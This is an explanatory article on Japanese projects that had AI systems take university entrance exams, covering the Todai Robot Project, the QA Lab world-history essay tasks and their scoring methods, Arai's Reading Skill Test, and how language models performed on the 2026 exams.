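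In 2016 the project entered a system from NII, Yokohama National University and Nagoya University in a University of Tokyo mock exam from Yoyogi Seminar. The system scored 16 out of 60 in world history, against a mean of 14.5 among 620 students, for a deviation score of 51.8. Its advantage again came from the term questions, where it scored 9 out of 20 and students averaged 6.4. On the essays it scored 7 out of 40, below the student average of 8.1. In the same year, Nihon Unisys's multiple-choice system had a deviation score of 66.3 on the Benesse exam.

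Sakamoto and colleagues list four long-essay results for FelisCatusZero on mock exams, with small improvements to the system after each one:

| Test | System | Students' mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.2 | 20 |

They conclude that the system came close to the average student. However, the second result matches the long-essay mark in the official Sundai entry, so it may include manual help. The comparison also reflects the exam's difficulty as much as the system's ability, since students averaged only between 17 and 26 per cent of the marks on the first three tests.

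### Term questions

Eight out of ten on the Sundai term questions was unusually good. On the second-stage exams in QA Lab-2, Forst's first run answered 13 per cent of term questions correctly in the first phase and 32 per cent in the third, after the team improved its method.

The improved system first worked out what type of answer was needed, such as a person or a place. It then searched the textbooks and scored each candidate name by multiplying a measure of how well the surrounding passage matched the question by a measure of how well the name fitted the expected type. A city mentioned in a very relevant passage would therefore score zero if the answer had to be a person.

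In QA Lab-3, Forst answered 27 of 68 term questions correctly (40 per cent) in the first phase and 21 of 77 (27 per cent) in the second. The official overview puts Forst first both times, but KSU's paper reports 24 correct answers out of 77 in the second phase, which would put KSU ahead. Forst had started adding up the scores when the same name appeared in several documents, which sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

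### QA Lab-3 takes the essay task apart

After QA Lab-2, the organisers wanted to know where essay systems went wrong, so in QA Lab-3 they offered three subtasks alongside the complete task. In extraction, systems had to find passages containing the information needed for the essay. In summarisation, they had to turn supplied passages into an essay. In evaluation, they had to rank finished essays, ideally in the same order as a human expert.

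Extraction results were poor. The organisers measured nugget recall, the share of expected nuggets that appeared somewhere in the extracted passages. With passages up to three times the length of the essay, the best Japanese runs reached 29 per cent in the first phase and 20 per cent in the second. The best English run reached 6 per cent. Allowing ten times the length raised the best Japanese results only to 32 and 28 per cent. An essay based only on these passages would have missed most of the expected content.

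For summarisation, the organisers also gave systems the correct nuggets. According to Shibuki and colleagues, this improved the essays, but their content scores remained low. Some essays were worse than those from the complete task, and the organisers wondered whether a lack of unity was the cause.

Forst's entry in the evaluation subtask used a rough test of shared words to count how many nuggets appeared to match each essay in the first phase. By this count, KSU's essays matched 11 to 16 nuggets when the system was given the correct material and at most 5 when it had to find the material itself, so searching was KSU's main weakness. But Forst's own essays matched fewer nuggets with the correct material than without it on four of the five exam papers, which suggests a problem in its summarisation step.

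Human judges also rated writing quality on a four-point scale, without checking whether the content was true. In the first phase, Forst's main system averaged 3.96 for grammar and 3.81 for fluency, as expected for sentences copied from textbooks. It averaged only 2.56 for clear references, meaning whether a reader could tell what words like "it" referred to, and 2.23 for coherence and structure. Shibuki and colleagues found the same two weaknesses in most systems.

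Forst's highest Pyramid score in QA Lab-3, 0.219, came from a third system, which looked for the most similar question in a collection of about 1,200 past essay questions and copied its answer. In the conference slides, Sakamoto, Ishioroshi and colleagues (*Forst*) note that the collection included test questions, so the score doesn't show that the system could answer new ones.

### Did automatic scores agree with human marks?

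The table compares human marks for long essays with the automatic scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that essays with higher automatic scores tended to receive lower human marks. QA Lab-2 used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves. The figures for QA Lab-3 are Spearman's, which compares only the order of the essays, so figures from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

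| Essays | Pyramid | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA Lab-2, Japanese | 0.818 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| QA Lab-3, phase 1, Japanese | 0.728 | 0.677 | 0.599 |
| QA Lab-3, phase 2, Japanese | 0.428 | 0.620 | 0.120 |
| QA Lab-3, phase 2, English | 0.086 | −0.263 | −0.343 |

The strong result for the Pyramid method in QA Lab-2 is based on very few essays. The organisers were able to have only each team's main run marked, and the published significance levels imply a sample of about 15. In their slides, Shibuki and colleagues plot the human marks on a scale that ends at 7, although the maximum mark was 30. The comparison therefore shows how well the method separates bad essays from slightly better ones, but not whether it would identify a good one. The later figures are also unstable, since the second phase of QA Lab-3 had only four essays to rank for each question.

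In Japanese, no team's evaluation method agreed with the expert better than the Pyramid scores did. The best was Forst's, which counted matching nuggets and reached 0.596 and 0.404 in the two phases. One English entry from DGLab appeared to do better than Pyramid, at 0.333, but Jiang later found a programming error that made its scores meaningless. In *Automatic Evaluation of World History Essay Using Chronological and Geographical Measures*, some of the organisers (Sakamoto, Shibuki and colleagues) also proposed checking whether an essay's dates and places were consistent.

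Strict human marking may partly explain the low scores. In the second phase, DGLab had the highest total for five long Japanese essays, with 15 points, 12 of them from one question on Russian foreign policy. Forst and KSU had 9 each and IMTKU had 3. No system scored above zero on the question about the Netherlands. All the English essays received negative marks, with totals from −30 to −67, presumably because the examiner deducted points for errors. The organisers concluded in their slides that the human marking had been "too strict" and needed another look.

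## What was concluded about machine reading, and has it held up?

The QA Lab organisers drew technical lessons about building and testing question-answering systems. Noriko Arai, who led the Todai Robot Project, concluded that AI could not understand what it read and so could not pass the hardest entrance exams. By 2026 language models were passing these exams with higher total scores than any student, though one of the best models still did badly on world-history essays.

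### The organisers' lessons

After three rounds, the organisers knew that real exam questions did not fit a single sequence of processing steps, which is why their plan for shared modules had failed. In their slides for QA Lab-3, Shibuki and colleagues call the earlier multiple-choice results "good" and the written answers "unsatisfactory", and ask why. They compare essay writing to summarising several documents to answer a particular question. They expected better summarising and text generation, with clearer references and structure, to improve the essays as a whole.

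The organisers had not finished answering their own question when QA Lab ended, and they gave no general verdict on whether machines can read. On the last slide, they wrote that they were "still struggling with failure analysis" and with measuring how much each component contributed. A low essay mark could come from a poor search, a poor summary or a harsh examiner, so it is little evidence about reading until someone separates these causes.

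Their next task, Poli-Info at NTCIR-14, moved from exams to political information. Systems worked on the minutes of Japanese local assemblies, for instance by summarising what members had said. Summarising was still part of the work, but the systems could no longer be compared with students.

### Arai's conclusion

In *The impact of AI*, Arai (2015) compared methods for answering the National Center Test's history questions. The best had reached 68 per cent. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, reached 65 per cent after researchers rewrote the true-or-false items by hand as factoid questions. Arai thought that reaching 80 per cent would most likely require deeper analysis of language. Nihon Unisys soon came close, with 76 points in 2015 and 77 in 2016, mostly by searching and counting words.

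By November 2016 Arai had drawn a broader conclusion, telling The Japan Times that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Arai's reasoning, given in an undated article published by Benesse, is that present and near-future AI cannot understand meaning and can only give statistical answers based on large amounts of data. Arai concludes that it therefore cannot handle specific, concrete problems or problems it has not seen before, and cannot pass the entrance exams of the most selective national universities.

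The evidence came from the project's yearly mock exams, in which its deviation score across all subjects was 45.1 in 2013, 47.3 in 2014, 57.8 in 2015 and 57.1 in 2016. As in world history, the jump in 2015 coincided with the change of exam company and may overstate the improvement. According to NII, the 2016 score gave the system at least an 80 per cent chance of admission to some department at 512 of 584 private universities, but at only 23 of 172 national and other public ones.

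The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject (maximum mark) | 2015 mark | 2015 deviation score | 2016 mark | 2016 deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World history (100) | 76 | 66.5 | 77 | 66.3 |
| Japanese history (100) | 55 | 54.8 | 52 | 52.9 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 75 | 64.0 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 77 | 65.8 | 59 | 55.5 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 46.5 | 62 | 59.0 |
| Japanese (200) | 90 | 45.1 | 96 | 49.7 |
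| English, written (200) | 80 | 48.4 | 95 | 50.5 |
| English, listening (50) | 16 | 40.5 | 14 | 36.2 |

The three language papers were the weakest in 2016, as Arai's explanation would predict. But the system was a collection of programs. Separate teams worked on each subject, and the project counted the best result in each.

People also did some of the reading. In physics they translated the questions into a form that a program could process, and in mathematics they corrected parts of the automatic translation. Without these corrections, the 2016 system would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper, below the student means of 54.4 and 46.5. By a rough calculation from NII's figures, its overall deviation score would have fallen from 57.1 to about 54, even if it had kept the help in physics. This strengthens Arai's case, because the software read even less well than the published scores suggest.

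Difficulty for humans was a poor guide to difficulty for the machine. On a University of Tokyo mock exam in 2016, the project's software answered four of the six mathematics questions for science applicants completely, with no human help. It scored 80 out of 120 against a student mean of 30.8, a deviation score of 76.2. Once a program has turned such a question into formulas, algebra software can solve it, but no similar method existed for an essay about the causes of a war.

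The Japan Times reported in November 2016 that the team was giving up its attempt to get into the University of Tokyo. The overall result had barely changed from the year before, and the researchers planned to turn to the skills that written answers require.

Popular accounts have inflated what the robot achieved. Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017), a report on a TED talk by Arai, attributes that result to the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The robot's all-subject deviation score of 57.1 came from Benesse's mock of the National Center Test, and corresponds to beating about 76 per cent of students if marks were normally distributed. Another common claim is that the robot's essays were better than most students'. NII's figures support this for one long essay in 2015, which had a deviation score of 61.8 and may have involved manual help. The short essays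 that year scored 44.4, and the long essay in 2016 scored 45.6.

### The Reading Skill Test

Arai told the TED audience it was alarming that a program that understood nothing could beat so many students, because many students might also be repeating facts without understanding them. To find out, Arai developed the Reading Skill Test, which more than 40,000 people, mostly school students, took between April 2016 and early 2018.

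The test uses short passages from textbooks, dictionaries and newspapers, and each passage contains the information needed to answer the question. It has six types of question. Students must work out what a pronoun refers to, identify the subject and object of a sentence, draw an inference, match examples to a definition, decide whether two sentences mean the same, or match a sentence to a diagram.

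One item compares two sentences. In the first, the shogunate (Japan's military government) expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and ordered the daimyo (its regional lords) to guard the coasts. In the second, the Portuguese were expelled and the daimyo ordered the shogunate to guard the coasts. Only 57.4 per cent of junior high school students and 72.3 per cent of high school students recognised that the meanings differ, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A program that only compared keywords would also fail, since both sentences contain the same names, date and events.

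In another item, students read that "Alex" is a name for both women and men, short for "Alexandra" or "Alexander". They then had to choose the short form of "Alexandra" from four options. Only 37.9 per cent of junior high school students and 64.6 per cent of high school students chose "Alex".

Students receive different questions at random, so a plain count of correct answers would be unfair. The test instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability while accounting for question difficulty. Arai's team also uses it to find and remove faulty questions, which good readers get right no more often than poor readers. The team discards results from students who answered too fast to have read the text.

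About half of those tested did no better than chance on inference, definitions and comparing sentences, and about 15 per cent did no better than chance on pronouns and sentence structure. Arai reported a correlation of 0.8 between estimated reading ability and high-school entrance exam scores, and concluded that many students cannot read their own textbooks. Schools should therefore test reading early and teach it, especially since Arai expected AI to take over half of white-collar work by 2030 and leave people the jobs that depend on understanding.

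It is harder to tell how many students misunderstood a sentence than how many answered wrongly, because some may have guessed correctly. If everyone who failed to understand the shogunate item guessed at random, only about 15 per cent of the junior high school students understood it. If they all wrongly answered "same", 57 per cent understood it. Participation was voluntary, so the sample may not represent Japanese students as a whole. The correlation also does not establish that poor reading causes poor exam results, since both could reflect other differences between students.

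Even with these reservations, the results are worrying, and they do not depend on any theory about AI. The comparison with the robot is weaker, because students and a keyword program can fail the same question for different reasons. A student may be tired or careless, or may follow the sentence but lose track of who gave the order.

### What a good mark can show

The first of two steps in Arai's argument is that a system can score well without understanding. The history results support this, because the programmers knew how their systems worked. Nihon Unisys's main co-occurrence solver, for example, earned more than half the available points on its own by checking which names tend to appear together. Many exam questions therefore do not require comprehension, at least from a machine that can search every textbook.

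The exam is a poor test of comprehension, because software can score badly when it lacks knowledge or cannot read a map or process audio, and can score well by using word counts. We know that the Todai Robot did not understand the questions mainly from its makers' explanation of what it did instead.

The second step generalizes from this robot to AI as a whole. The project had tried the methods of its time with a few teams per subject, and scores in several subjects were still improving or fluctuating from year to year. Its failure showed that these methods were not enough. To show that no AI could succeed in the near future, Arai also had to claim that any system based on statistics must fail on new problems. The English exam soon provided a test of that claim.

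### The English result of 2019

The telecommunications company NTT, which had led the project's work on English, continued that work after 2016. *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*, a joint announcement by NII and NTT, reports 185 out of 200 on the 2019 National Center Test, a deviation score of 64.1. In 2016 the project's English system had scored 95 on the Benesse mock exam, a deviation score of 50.5. The exams were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

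The main change was XLNet, a neural network that had learned general patterns of language from a huge amount of text. Researchers could adapt it to a particular kind of question with relatively few examples. It produced the 185 points when combined with NTT's own methods, and reached 154 points and a deviation score of 57.0 without them.

Those extra methods were partly exam technique. One type of question requires picking out the sentence that does not belong in a paragraph. The deep-learning system had answered only 6 of 15 such questions correctly on the tests of 2017 to 2019. There were few real examples to learn from, so the team generated artificial ones by changing the order of sentences in ordinary texts. After training on these, the system answered all 15 correctly. For questions on stress and pronunciation, it looked words up in pronunciation dictionaries.

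Scores in a subject that had seemed stuck near the student average rose well above it in three years, and the biggest advance came from statistical methods. A sceptic could fairly call this more evidence of scoring without understanding. NTT itself listed leaflets, advertisements, graphs and conversations as unsolved, because they require common sense and knowledge beyond language.

### Language models take the exams

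In 2021 the Common Test for University Admissions, which is also multiple-choice, replaced the National Center Test. In January 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave that year's papers to ChatGPT, which answered 97 per cent correctly across 15 subjects and scored full marks in nine, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking among the models tested. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ChatGPT's lowest score was 90 per cent, in Japanese. For comparison, three exam companies estimated the student averages on the 2025 test at 62.0 per cent for humanities and 63.3 per cent for science, according to Benesse.

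The University of Tokyo's own exam is a harder test because candidates must write their answers and a person has to mark them. Two groups gave it to AI models in 2026. LifePrompt supplied the questions as images, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the written answers. Nagase (ナガセ), which runs the Toshin cram schools, supplied typed text, with images only for figures, and marked the answers using a scheme its staff had drawn up that day (*2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る*, 2026).

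| Exam, 2026 | Model | Markers | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, including Common Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Kawaijuku | 503 of 550 | Top successful applicant: 453 |
| Science, including Common Test | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Kawaijuku | 496 of 550 | Top successful applicant: 453 |
| Humanities, including Common Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Kawaijuku | 452 of 550 | Top successful applicant: 434 |
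| Second-stage exam, humanities and science | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Toshin staff | Over 80% each | Usual pass line, with Common Test: about 60% |
| World history | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Kawaijuku | 25% | None reported |
| World history | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Kawaijuku | 80% | None reported |

The LifePrompt results come from Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), which relays a report in the Nikkei newspaper. Kyodo News reports that GPT-4 failed the exam in 2024 and that o1, a later OpenAI model, passed in 2025. In mathematics for science applicants, ChatGPT's score rose from 38 points to the full 120 in a year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026).

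World history is the exception. In 2016 the Todai Robot Project's system scored 16 out of 60, or 27 per cent, on a University of Tokyo mock exam. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which outscored every successful applicant overall, got 25 per cent in world history. The comparison is rough because the papers and markers were different. News reports also vary on what the 25 per cent covers. Kyodo News applies it to essay-style questions in subjects like world history, while The Asia Business Daily gives it as the score for world history as a whole. On essays alone, the 2016 system scored 7 out of 40, or about 18 per cent.

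According to The Asia Business Daily, the markers found that GPT-5.2 had the knowledge but connected it poorly. The model also lost marks for exceeding the length limits. Weak connections had spoiled the QA Lab essays too. Students also find these essays hard. They averaged 22 per cent on the essay questions alone in the Sundai mock exam of 2015 and 20 per cent in the Yoyogi mock exam of 2016.

Gemini scored 80 per cent on the same paper, so the low mark cannot reflect a limit of AI in general. The mark is also consistent with GPT-5.2's overall score of over 80 per cent in Nagase's test. World history is worth 60 of the 440 points in the humanities second-stage exam, so a candidate can lose three-quarters of the history points and still pass 80 per cent overall. The way the testers presented the questions may also have affected the results. Where the exam gave no character limit, Nagase worked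 one out from the number of lines on the answer sheet and gave it to the models, which should have made overlong answers less likely.

Nagase did find weaknesses in reading. The models had trouble taking information from diagrams. In Japanese history, candidates must interpret historical sources and restate their content in historians' terms, but the models tended only to summarise the sources.

### What remains of Arai's argument

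Arai's prediction about the hardest universities and the reason given for it have both proved wrong. Nagase ran its test immediately after each exam to keep published answers from influencing the results. The models had not seen these questions, yet they scored far above the pass line.

The claim that AI does not understand meaning is harder to settle. By Arai's reasoning, a score of 503 out of 550 does not prove understanding any more than 76 points in world history did. Satoshi Kurihara, head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, took a similar view in Kyodo News, comparing the models to calculators and calling for a rethink of exams that test memory and calculation. In 2016, however, the makers of the history systems could point to the word counts behind an answer, while a language model acquires its methods in training, and nobody can read them off its design in the same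 way. And if no exam result could count as evidence of understanding, the Todai Robot's failures cannot count as evidence that AI lacks it.

Arai has since shifted the argument to reliability. In *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について*, a set of slides for Japan's education ministry, Arai (新井, 2024) accepts that ChatGPT responds to instructions flexibly and quite accurately. But Arai argues that invented facts have no fundamental cure, because ChatGPT is designed to produce plausible text and true statements are more of a by-product. The slides include ChatGPT's answer to a 2022 University of Tokyo question, and a marker gave the answer zero. Every century in it was wrong. It said Babur conquered Turkestan in the 13th century, but he lived in the 16th and conquered northern India.

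The 2026 results weaken this example, since the markers criticised GPT-5.2's reasoning but credited its knowledge. The concern behind it remains. Markers deduct a few points for a false statement, but a student who uses the same answer to learn history may believe it. Arai argues that almost nobody will notice such errors without strong reading skills, practice in checking facts and expertise in the subject. Most schoolchildren lack the expertise, and results from the Reading Skill Test suggest that many also lack the reading skills.
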